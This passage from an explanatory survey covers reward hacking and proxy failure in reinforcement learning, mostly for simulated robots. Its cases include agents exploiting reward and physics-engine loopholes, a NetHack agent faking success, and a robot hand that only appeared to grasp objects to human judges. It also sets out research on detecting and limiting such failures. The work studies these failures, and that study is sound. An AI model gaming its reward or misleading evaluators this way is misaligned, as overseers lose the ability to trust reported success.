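An LQG controller is exactly optimal for a cost and a plant model that someone wrote down beforehand. Engineers who train robots by reinforcement learning in simulation likewise supply a reward formula and a physics engine, the program that calculates how bodies move and collide. Either can be wrong. The reward may measure something other than the task, or the physics engine may allow movements that are impossible in the real world. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by which of the two was wrong, and for borderline cases they consider whether the researchers fixed the problem by changing the reward or the simulator.

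### The bicycle that rode in circles

A robot that earns a reward only when it finishes its task may learn very slowly, since a policy that starts at random might never finish. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then to ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

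Suppose a bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres, each lap takes it 40 metres closer and then 40 metres further away, so it earns 40 points and ends where it began. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points in total, whereas 26 laps earn 1,040, and the bicycle can keep circling to earn more. The direct route earns about three times as many points per metre ridden, so it would still have the higher return if later rewards were discounted strongly enough.

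A combat benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II had the same fault. Samvelyan and colleagues, whose account Dharna and colleagues reproduce, rewarded simulated soldiers for damaging the enemy's shields. Some shields regenerate, and the reward function subtracted nothing when they did. The trained soldiers let the shields recover and shot at them again when they could have defeated the enemy.

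### A bonus that cancels around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for situations closer to success. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the bonus is simply the change in potential. Progress earns points, and losing the same progress costs the same number of points.

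Klassen's slides compare this potential-based bonus with the one-sided kind in a small example without discounting. The bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal after the fourth. Each step earns −1 point, except the final step into the goal, which earns 100. The one-sided bonus adds 3 points for each step forward between positions. The potential-based bonus assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal.

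| Route | No bonus | One-sided bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the one-sided bonus, the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, so it can reach any total by repeating the loop. The same loop loses 2 points with the potential-based bonus, as it would with no bonus.

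The cancellation holds for any path. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Around a loop with γ = 1, the start and end are the same and the sum is zero. With γ slightly below 1, a small remainder is left. If the designer also sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt can end, every complete attempt from a given start receives the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀). Adding the same number to every policy's value cannot change which policy is best.

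This is one of the rare safe proxies that Skalse and colleagues' theorem allows, since it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Ng and colleagues also proved that if a designer knows nothing further about the task, any bonus of another form may make a worse policy optimal. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to such bonuses.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The bicycle story has no ground-truth control, but a recent experiment on the same fault has one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained a simulated agent to cross a 9 by 9 grid while seeing only the squares near it. In one task, a wall with a single opening blocked the way. In the other, the wall was a strip of lava, and stepping into it ended the attempt. They changed only the reward, kept the training algorithm and its settings the same, and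 ran every combination ten times. They then tested the policies by measuring success on the task without any bonus.

On the task with the wall, agents trained on the task reward alone reached the goal in 100 per cent of the final tests, and agents with a potential based on straight-line distance reached it in 97 per cent. Agents with a one-sided bonus for the same distance never reached it. In all 20 runs with the one-sided bonus, across both tasks, the agent failed to learn and looped in nearly every test. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that moving back and forth for ever between two neighbouring squares can earn a discounted bonus of about 2.0, comparable to the full return for reaching the goal.

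The experiment meets three of the conditions for a clear case of proxy failure. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the true objective separately, trained other agents on it with the same algorithm and budget, and had no person or second learner in the loop. But they used only one training algorithm, and their small software grid is very different from a real robot.

The potential-based form also caused problems. The potential was −1 at the start and rose to 0 at the goal, but it also had to be 0 in the lava, where attempts end. Halfway along the route, a step into the lava therefore earned a bonus of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole attempt, the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, so dying is never the better plan. Early in training, however, the agent's behaviour is close to random and the algorithm responds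 to rewards over short stretches. During the first 500,000 steps, agents with the straight-line potential died in 53 per cent of attempts, compared with 23 per cent for agents trained on the task reward alone.

A potential based on the shortest path around obstacles worked better and sped up learning in the lava task. But when Khabibullaev and Dandekar narrowed the agent's view, three of ten runs with this potential on the easier wall task got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten runs with only the task reward learned. They suspected the cause was a small leftover bonus that the agent received at every step, even when it stood still, so they reversed the bonus's sign. Two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown. The theorem guarantees that adding a potential doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy.

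Robot designers have mostly used ordinary reward shaping, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compared it with potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot. Potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster, but it was much less sensitive to the size of each bonus.

### The block that turned over

Ng and colleagues' bonus protects a correct task reward but cannot fix one that measures the wrong thing. In a well-known case from 2017, Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack one toy block on another. Part of the reward depended on the height of the first block's bottom face, which rises when the arm lifts the block. Flipping the block upside down also raises that face, and the arm did that instead.

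If both blocks are 4 centimetres tall, the bottom face of the upper block is 4 centimetres above the table when the block is stacked correctly. If the block lies upside down on the table instead, that face is on top, also at 4 centimetres. Both outcomes therefore receive the same height reward, and flipping a block is easier than grasping it, lifting it and setting it down precisely. Measuring the height of the block's centre would remove this loophole, because the centre of an overturned block is no higher than before.

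A designer could easily make this mistake, since height is a good sign of stacking as long as the block stays upright. Height stops indicating stacking in a position the designer did not consider, so the case resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

### Surfing on boxes

The best-known examples of a faulty physics engine come from a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues (2020), which Dharna and colleagues describe. Two teams of simulated agents played among movable walls, blocks and ramps in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them.

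In the first version of Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, the playing field had no edge. The hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the field and added a penalty for leaving it. After that, the agents developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for. Hiders barricaded themselves in with blocks, and seekers used ramps to get over the walls.

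Later strategies relied on physics that does not exist in the real world. Seekers moved a box next to a ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. A person standing on a box cannot move it this way without pushing against something outside it, but the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that let the ramps pass through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use them.

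Whether this counts as proxy failure depends on the true objective. The reward correctly recorded who won the game. Baker and colleagues also wanted strategies that a human player might try, but whether a strategy qualifies is a matter of judgement, and Dharna and colleagues do not mention any measurement of it. If someone had wanted real robots to play hide-and-seek, box surfing would be a clear failure, because the score would depend on a force the robots could not produce.

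The experiment is also weak evidence about systems in which nobody responds to the measure, because each team trained against another learner. The seekers needed a way into the shelters only because the hiders had learned to build them. But the seekers exploited a flaw in the physics engine, which a single agent with an obstacle to cross could also have found.

### The humanoid that moved on its hips

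Dharna and colleagues describe another MuJoCo case alongside the hide-and-seek games. In a standard benchmark, a simulated humanoid must move forward as fast as possible, and the simulator ends the attempt if the humanoid's torso drops below a set height. The cut-off saves computing time. It also makes learning easier, because a humanoid that walks well and then falls would otherwise thrash on the ground and lower the score for its earlier good steps.

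Batra and colleagues (2024) removed the cut-off. Their algorithm searched for many different gaits and classified them by the proportion of time each foot spent on the ground. They expected a value of zero for both feet to be impossible, but the humanoid came close by falling over at once and sliding forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly ever touching the ground.

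This result is hard to call a failure. Batra and colleagues wanted a varied collection of gaits and deliberately removed the rule that excluded this one, and the search found a gait they had thought impossible. No true objective became worse. Dharna and colleagues group it with exploits of bugs in physics engines, but they do not identify a bug in their account. A real humanoid could presumably fall over and drag itself along on its hips, though perhaps less smoothly.

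The case shows that a height cut-off is part of the task specification, even though it is not in the reward formula. If Batra and colleagues had wanted upright walking and forgotten the cut-off, the same gait would have been a fault in the reward. In earlier work by Cully and colleagues, a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet, again during a search for varied ways of moving.

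### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions in code, which saves engineers much of the trial and error. Text2Reward, for example, turns a written description of a task into a reward function for a simulated robot. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024, also revises its reward functions repeatedly. GPT-4 writes a reward function, Eureka trains a policy with it, and GPT-4 uses statistics from the training run to revise the function. Eureka keeps the version whose policies do best at the task. Its rewards outperformed human-written ones on a range of simulated robot tasks.

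A language model can make the same mistakes as a human designer, because it also works from a description rather than from contact with the objects. Suppose it has to write a reward for an arm that slides a puck to within 5 centimetres of a target, and it subtracts the puck's distance from the target, in metres, at every step. Once the puck has stopped, a success at 4 centimetres scores −0.04 per step, only slightly better than the −0.06 for a failure at 6 centimetres. If the formula also subtracts a little for large movements, a gentle failed attempt can outscore a vigorous successful one. A separate bonus for success would fix this.

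Eureka's loop can catch such an error because the success rate stays low while the reward rises. However, the loop can only correct what the success test measures. If the test checks only where the puck ends up, it does not penalise a policy that jerks the arm violently or would crush a fragile object. Repeatedly revising the reward is also a search that optimises a proxy, in this case the success test.

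A case from the dungeon video game NetHack shows how a success test can fail. According to Dharna and colleagues, Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model, a network that scores behaviour, on a language model's judgements of what looks like progress in the game. They then used those scores to train an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, far more than earlier methods.

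When the researchers examined how the agent had succeeded, they found that it never left the first level. It hunted and ate a particular mould that causes hallucinations in the game, which make monsters appear as other creatures. Eventually a monster next to the agent appeared as the Oracle, and this counted as success because the check tested only the displayed symbol. Earlier algorithms had trained with the same check without finding the loophole. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that the reward from the language model made the search more capable and so exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game.

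### Whether these were only bugs

A sceptic can point out that people noticed most of these faults easily and fixed them with little effort. The bicycle's circles were obvious from its path, and Randløv and Alstrøm report in their abstract that they solved the combined task of balancing and reaching a goal. Anyone who watched the robot arm could see that the block was upside down, and another reference point on the block would have corrected the reward. Baker and colleagues enclosed the field to stop the hiders from running away. Restoring the cut-off removes the humanoid's hip gait.

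Transfer to a real robot is a further safeguard against simulator faults, because a policy that depends on impossible physics stops working there. The failed transfer takes time and may damage the robot, but it reveals the problem. Reward faults can survive the transfer, so a real bicycle with the same policy could still ride in circles.

The sceptic's case is weaker where the score showed no sign of a problem. In another StarCraft experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, rewards were rising and the researchers thought training was going as planned. They discovered only by watching the games that their agents had left the area in which the trained policy controlled them. The game's built-in program had taken over and was winning the battles. The researchers changed the boundary to prevent this. Similarly, a 40 per cent success rate in NetHack looked like a breakthrough until somebody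 examined the play. Both exploits were bizarre enough to recognise on sight, but a policy that was only slightly worse than its score suggested would have been much harder to spot.

The first repair did not always stop the exploits. After Baker and colleagues enclosed the playing field, their agents found box surfing and the disappearing ramps, and Dharna and colleagues do not report a repair for either. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiment, loops appeared in some runs even after the textbook remedy for them, and the researchers' attempted fix did not work. The NetHack loophole went unnoticed until a stronger search found it, so clean training runs may reflect the weakness of past searches as much as the quality of the reward. Flaws in a trained simulator may be even harder to remove, because it has no individual line of code to correct.

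Careful people also miss faults in reward functions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised eight simple checks, applied them to published reward functions for self-driving cars, and found "near-universal flaws". But neither their survey nor a collection of striking anecdotes shows how often agents learn to exploit such flaws.

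## A simulated robot hand judged by people on a screen

People who watch a robot can notice faults that a reward formula doesn't capture, such as Popov and colleagues' overturned block. But a robot may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too many for people to supply the reward by scoring it all themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a neural network to predict people's judgements and used its predictions as the reward.

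### How comparisons become a reward

The method runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in a simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward from the reward model. In the second, a program shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's recent behaviour. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". In the third, the program refits the reward model to these answers, and the updated model supplies the rewards for further training. Because the clips are recent, people keep judging the robot's current behaviour as the policy changes.

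To fit the model, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person is more likely to choose the clip with the higher total reward:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Here R(A) is the sum of the rewards that the model assigns to the successive moments of clip A. If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 1, the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that the person will choose A. If the person chooses A, fitting widens the gap between the two totals a little; if the person chooses B, fitting narrows it by more, because the prediction was worse. Only the difference matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would also give 73 per cent. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

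A gap of 5 gives a probability above 99 per cent, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the two predictions to about 71 and 94 per cent and reduces the influence of a single mistake on the model.

In the simulated robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. The rest came throughout training, at a rate that fell by half over the first two million time steps. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models side by side and mostly asked about pairs of clips on which the three disagreed, although this made the results worse on some tasks.

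The researchers tested the method on eight robot tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the policy. With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, writing a backflip reward by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

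### The hand between the camera and the object

People judging a robot from video clips can compare only what they see. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large joint torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because torque is not visible in a clip. They also told the contractors who compared the clips to decide only on events they had seen.

OpenAI's post describes a failure of this kind that the paper leaves out. The researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts on a screen. The hand moved to a position between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. Dharna and colleagues point out that the judges saw the scene from a single angle. In a flat image, a hand 10 centimetres in front of a ball can look much like a hand that has closed around it.

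*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions the hand and gives a mathematical analysis of judges who see only part of a scene. In its model, the judge estimates from the visible evidence how good the behaviour was, and training maximises that estimate instead of the true value.

Suppose that a real grasp is worth 1 and a miss 0, and that a judge who sees the hand in front of the object thinks a grasp is 70 per cent likely. Hovering there is worth nothing but gets a reward of 0.7. Early in training, attempts that leave the object in plain view might succeed 30 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.3. The hand would have to succeed more than 70 per cent of the time for grasping to get the higher reward, but it would get little practice because training would favour hovering.

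Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as the amount by which the judge's estimate exceeds the true value. For the hovering hand, this error is 0.7. They compared a policy that is best by the judge's estimates but not in reality with one that is best in reality but not by those estimates. They proved that if each situation always produces the same view, the first policy either makes the judge overestimate it more than the second, or gives up real value so that the judge underestimates it less. A robot that interrupted its work to hold each finished piece up to the camera would be giving up real value in this way.

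OpenAI fixed the problem without changing the learning method, by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth. In the example above, if the lines reduced the judge's confidence that the hand had grasped the object from 70 to 10 per cent, hovering would earn 0.1, less than clumsy attempts at grasping. OpenAI reports that it dealt with "this particular problem", but not how well the hand grasped afterwards.

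The evidence for this well-known case is thin. OpenAI published a short description and an animation, but did not report the number of runs or how often the hand actually held the object. There was also no ground-truth control, such as a hand trained on contact forces, so the hand may never have been able to grasp. In that case, the true objective stayed low rather than falling. However, a reward based on contact would not have rewarded blocking the camera, so the hovering very probably came from the proxy.

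### Feedback that stops too early

Christiano and colleagues documented another failure much better. On the simulated robot tasks and a set of Atari games, they tested their usual method against a version that collected all its comparisons at the beginning of training. The robot results are averages over five runs of 700 comparisons each, and the Atari results are averages over three runs of 5,000 or 5,500 comparisons each. A program, not a person, answered every comparison by choosing the clip with the higher true reward, so the answers contained no mistakes.

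Policies trained only on the initial comparisons did poorly. Christiano and colleagues single out Pong, in which two players knock a ball back and forth and score when the opponent misses. In some runs the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely.

Their explanation is that the policy's behaviour changes as it learns, taking it into situations that the first clips did not cover. The reward model has captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can lead to bizarre behaviour. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, add that the model has to estimate rewards in unfamiliar situations and may overestimate them.

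Pong shows how this could happen. An untrained player loses almost every point, so the early clips show many points lost and hardly any won. The reward model can learn from these clips that losing a point is bad, but it can learn very little about winning one. It then scores an endless rally as highly as anything else. With continued feedback, some later clips would show the policy winning a point, and the program would choose them over clips of the rally.

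An endless rally scores zero, which is better than an untrained player's steady losses, so the true score did not fall below its starting level. The case still counts as proxy failure because training increased an unwanted behaviour that training on the true score would have discouraged. Christiano and colleagues also trained policies on the real game score, so the Pong case has a comparison that the hand case lacks.

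A reward model from the end of training can also fail, so the quality of the early clips may not be the whole explanation. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took the reward models from successful runs on nine games, froze them and trained new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than agents with continuing feedback in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. The new agents had found loopholes in a reward model that had worked well for the agent trained alongside it. With continuing feedback, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, but they found lasting reward hacking only with frozen models.

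Continued feedback would not have corrected the hand's behaviour, however. If OpenAI trained it by the usual procedure, people went on comparing new clips while it hovered, and every answer in favour of hovering made the reward model worse. New comparisons correct the model only where the judges can tell good behaviour from bad. People can also misjudge behaviour they see clearly. In some of Ibarz and colleagues' games, human judges favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting rewards left it stuck repeating useless behaviour.

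Since these experiments, many robot researchers have moved from comparing clips to having people correct a real robot's actions during training. The method in *BEE* (2026) uses such corrections and succeeded in an average of 91.2 per cent of attempts across three real tasks and one simulated task. *ROVE* (2026) addresses corrections that are clumsy because a humanoid is hard for a person to steer. Some researchers still use clip comparisons. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses far fewer human answers, only 5 or 10 per task on a real arm, and *SPEAR* (2026) uses a vision-language model in place of the person.

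### The judge as a measuring instrument

A defender of the narrow view of Goodhart's law can dismiss the simulated hand as a counterexample because people supplied its reward. The usual descriptions encourage this dismissal. OpenAI writes of policies that "trick the evaluators", and DeepMind (2020) says the agent learned to fool the human evaluator.

But the judges, unlike a bank manager under a monetary target, had nothing to gain from a high score, and nobody reports that they changed their standards in response to one. They served as a measuring instrument, like the frequency meter in Layzell's experiment.

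There is also no sign that the hand's policy involved knowledge of a judge. Training adjusted a network to raise a number, and positions in front of the camera raised it. Lang and colleagues call such behaviour "deceptive inflation", but they define the term by how far the judge overestimates the policy and how well the policy scores as a result. Their definition does not require an intention to deceive, although they note that other researchers include one.

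The camera angle misled the human judges, and a simple program that checked whether the hand overlapped the object in the image would have made the same mistake. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, the closest match is causal failure, because the hand changed the image without affecting the object.

Unlike a meter, a human judge can become suspicious. Lang and colleagues point out that a perfectly rational judge who knew exactly how the policy behaved would not be misled, even by an ambiguous picture. If the judges had realized that the hand was only hovering, and training had then found another pose that fooled them, the exchange would have started to resemble the one between a regulator and a bank, but OpenAI reports only one trick and one repair.

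The Pong rallies are better evidence that proxies can fail without people involved. A program answered every comparison correctly, and although the reward model was a trained network, it received no new answers and so could not respond to what the policy did. But the rallies occurred in a video game, and the remedy was to keep asking for comparisons. That is easy when a program can read the true score, but on a real robot someone has to check whether the object is actually in the hand.

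## Experiments that track proxy and true reward during training

In a simulator, a program can calculate the true objective as easily as the proxy. Researchers can therefore train policies on the proxy, record both, and see how the true objective changes as optimisation pressure rises. Neither Bird and Layzell's radio circuits nor OpenAI's simulated hand came with such records.

### Traffic, insulin and the size of the network

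In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt say that researchers had often observed reward hacking but had not studied it systematically. Their tests used four simulators, covering road traffic, a pandemic, the blood sugar of a patient with diabetes, and an Atari game. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each differing from the true reward in a way a designer could plausibly overlook. Some gave one penalty too little weight, and others replaced the intended quantity with a similar one. They trained the policies with three standard algorithms (PPO, SAC and IMPALA) and mainly varied the size of the neural network.

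As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell abruptly.

One of the abrupt changes occurred in a task where cars join a motorway from a slip road. A model of human drivers controls most of the cars, and the trained policy sets the acceleration of a car that has to merge. The true objective is a short average journey time, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. The car merges when the policy network is small, but above a certain network size it stops on the slip road and stays there. Merging would slow the traffic around it, so stopping raises the average speed by letting the more numerous cars on the motorway go faster.

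Suppose 20 cars, one of which has to merge, must travel 1,000 metres. If the car merges and everyone drives at 20 metres per second, each journey takes 50 seconds. If it stops and the other 19 speed up to 25 metres per second, the average speed rises to 23.75 metres per second. Those 19 journeys take 40 seconds each, but once the stopped car has waited ten minutes, the average journey time over all 20 cars is 68 seconds and still rising.

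The change may be abrupt because intermediate behaviour gains little proxy reward. A car that hesitates before merging still holds up the others, so the proxy reward is higher for a complete stop than for a slightly worse merge. Tests on only the smaller networks would not have revealed the change in advance. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed detecting policies that behave unlike a trusted one, and they tested several simple detectors.

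The change was gradual in the diabetes simulator, where the policy decides how much insulin to give. The proxy measured the health risk from blood sugar, while the true reward measured the expected cost to the patient. As the networks grew, the measured risk fell but the expected cost rose. Whether this is a failure depends on the patient, since someone who can afford the treatment may well prefer the lower risk.

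Pan and colleagues also made policies more capable without enlarging the network. In the traffic simulator, they let the policy choose its acceleration more finely. In the pandemic simulator, they increased the amount of random testing, which gave the policy less noisy data on infections. The true reward tended to fall in both cases, but the proxy showed no clear gain, so these results fit the definition of proxy failure less well. Longer training also lowered the true reward for one Atari proxy that had seemed harmless when they varied the size of the network.

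The traffic result compares separately trained policies of different sizes, rather than following one policy as its score improves. Using a larger network differs somewhat from applying more optimisation pressure, because a larger network can represent behaviour that a small one cannot, however long the small one trains.

### How often the true reward rises and then falls

The nine hand-written proxies cannot show how common the failure is, because the experimenters designed them to be flawed. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) drew the rewards at random instead. Their small simulated worlds were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip over, branching trees, and worlds of up to 512 situations where each action had random consequences. In each world they drew a true reward and a second reward, then mixed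 the two in different proportions. Each run used ten of these mixtures as proxies, ranging from close to the true reward to very different from it.

There were no neural networks and no trial and error. The experimenters used value iteration, a standard algorithm that calculates good policies from a complete description of the world. To vary the optimisation pressure, they added a bonus of strength α for acting at random, and defined the pressure as

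λ = e^(−α).

With a large bonus, λ is near 0 and the policy is almost random. As the bonus shrinks to zero, λ approaches 1 and the policy becomes optimal for the proxy. A different way of adding randomness gave much the same results.

Karwowski and colleagues rescaled each reward so that the worst policy had a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. They then measured the loss from over-optimisation as

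drop = (highest true value at any λ) − (true value at λ = 1).

If the true value climbs from 0.5 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.7, the drop is 0.1. The experiments yielded 30,400 data points. The true value dropped in 19.3 per cent of the experiments and kept rising or levelled off in the rest.

Even a tiny drop counts towards this figure, and small drops were much more common than large ones. The figure also depends on how the experimenters drew the rewards. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a random one, which robot designers don't do, so the figure doesn't estimate a failure rate for robots. The experiment is more informative about causes, because a mismatch between two ordinary reward functions was enough to produce the drop. Nobody selected the proxies for their loopholes, and the worlds contained no faulty physics. The algorithm could also calculate the best policy for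 the true reward, which provides a ground-truth control.

### Why the true reward turns downwards

Like the work of Skalse and colleagues, the explanation starts from the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. The combinations of frequencies that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces. In the interior, a search can move in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true value rises too. When the search reaches a face, it can't go any further in that direction, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and the true value may then fall.

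In a two-dimensional example, a delivery robot passes alternately through a corridor and a doorway. Let x be the share of corridor trips on which it drives fast, and y the share of doorway trips. Both lie between 0 and 1, so every policy is a point in a square. The proxy rewards speed in both places, with a value of 2x + y. The owners like speed in the corridor but not at the doorway, where someone may step out, so the true value is 3x − y. The directions in which the two values increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. The robot starts by choosing its speed at random.

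| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Search reaches the edge | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Best policy for the proxy | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

At first, training makes the robot faster both in the corridor and at the doorway, and the benefit in the corridor outweighs the harm at the doorway. Once the robot always drives fast in the corridor, it can raise its score only by driving fast through more doorways, and the true value falls. The true value can range from −1 to 3, a width of 4, so the drop of 0.25 is about 0.06 after rescaling.

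The drop depends on the angle between the two rewards. Here the proxy's direction is about 27 degrees from the perpendicular to the edge, so no true reward within 27 degrees of the proxy can fall along that edge. A proxy closer in angle to the true reward is therefore safer. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance each time the search turns at another face. The path bends further and further from the proxy's direction, so the true value is more likely to fall late in the search than early.

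The results from the random worlds loosely fit this account. More distant proxies produced larger drops and earlier peaks, but distance explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in the size of the drop. Agents that gave little weight to later rewards had slightly smaller drops. The number of situations in the world made no significant difference.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this failure is extremal, because the relation between proxy and true reward changes when the search reaches a limit. It can happen without any bizarre behavior, once the robot runs out of ways to increase the proxy reward that its owners also want.

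### Stopping before the peak

If the true value rises and then falls, the designers could stop training near the peak, but they can't see the peak if they know only the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that uses the proxy alone, plus a guess at how wrong it might be. The designers choose an angle θ that they believe is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when

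(gain in proxy value) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (steepness of the proxy),

where the steepness is the gain per unit of distance when nothing blocks the search. For the delivery robot, the steepness is √5, or about 2.24. With θ = 45 degrees, the threshold is 1.58. The robot gains 2.24 per unit on the way to the edge and only 1 per unit along it, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true value is highest on this path. With θ = 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.76 and training continues. That would be safe if the true reward really were within 20 degrees of the proxy.

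The rule removed every drop in their experiments, but it is pessimistic. It stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most of those rewards would still be rising. If the owners of the delivery robot had placed some value on speed at the doorway, making the true value 3x + y, the rule with θ = 45 degrees would have stopped training at 3.75 instead of 4.

On average, the early-stopping rule reduced the true reward by about 10 per cent in the random worlds, 20 per cent in the trees, 30 to 40 per cent in the grids and 44 per cent on the cliff. The results varied widely between runs. Half of the runs in the random worlds lost 0.1 per cent or less, and in some runs across all the environments the true reward was higher with early stopping than without it.

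Designers of a real robot would also have to estimate the angle θ, which the experimenters could calculate because they knew both rewards. An estimate that is too small may leave the robot with no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a sample of expensive expert judgements. They also sketch a procedure for requesting a better proxy whenever the rule would otherwise halt training, and prove that it ends at the best policy for the true reward, provided that the replacement proxies become ever more accurate.

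### Faults planted in simulated robots

An algorithm that calculates the best policy from a complete description of a small world can't overlook a loophole in the reward, but a robot that learns by trial and error might never come across it. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether such learners find loopholes. They used three standard robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics engine and planted one fault in each robot's reward.

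| Robot | Intended task | What triggers the fault | False reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, a jointed arm | Move the tip to a target | The tip stays in a small fixed region for 15 steps in a row | 50 points, once |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Run forward | Contact force above 400 at a forward speed above 3.5 | 10 times the contact force |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | Run forward | The front tip is below −0.23 at a forward speed above 6 | 1 point per millimetre below zero |

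The fault in Reacher acts like a hidden button that a robot can hold down to tamper with its reward. The other two simulate sensor failures. In a real legged robot, hard footfalls can overload the motion sensors and make the robot seem faster than it is. An optical sensor that measures speed by tracking the ground can make a similar error when it gets too close to the ground. The false rewards are large, with the one in Ant worth at least 4,000 points each time it is triggered.

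The ordinary learner was TD3, a common algorithm for continuous movements. The ground-truth control used the same algorithm and settings but trained on the reward without the fault. The experimenters ran each method ten times and measured performance on the intended task separately from the reward the robot received.

The ordinary learner exploited the planted faults. Its received reward rose, but it performed worse than the control on the intended task. In Ant, seeking hard contacts also seemed to prevent the robot from learning a stable gait. These results confirm, on simulated robots and with a ground-truth control, the basic finding that Pan and colleagues reported four years earlier.

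Opryshko and colleagues propose a safeguard that starts with a reward model fitted to rewards collected while the robot moves at random. Random movement rarely triggers a fault, so the model learns the ordinary reward without the false one. If the robot later receives a reward that differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the program makes two copies of the learner. It trains one with the surprising experience and the other without it, for the same number of updates. It then runs both policies and scores them by the current estimates of reward. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the program discards the experience and restarts the attempt.

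In Reacher, a copy trained on the 50-point reward tends to go to the button instead of the target. The current reward model assigns no reward to pressing the button, so this copy scores lower and the program rejects the experience.

With the safeguard, the robots performed about as well as the ground-truth control in all three tasks. The average for HalfCheetah was slightly lower, but within the range of uncertainty. Training took 1.8 times as long for Reacher, 3 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah.

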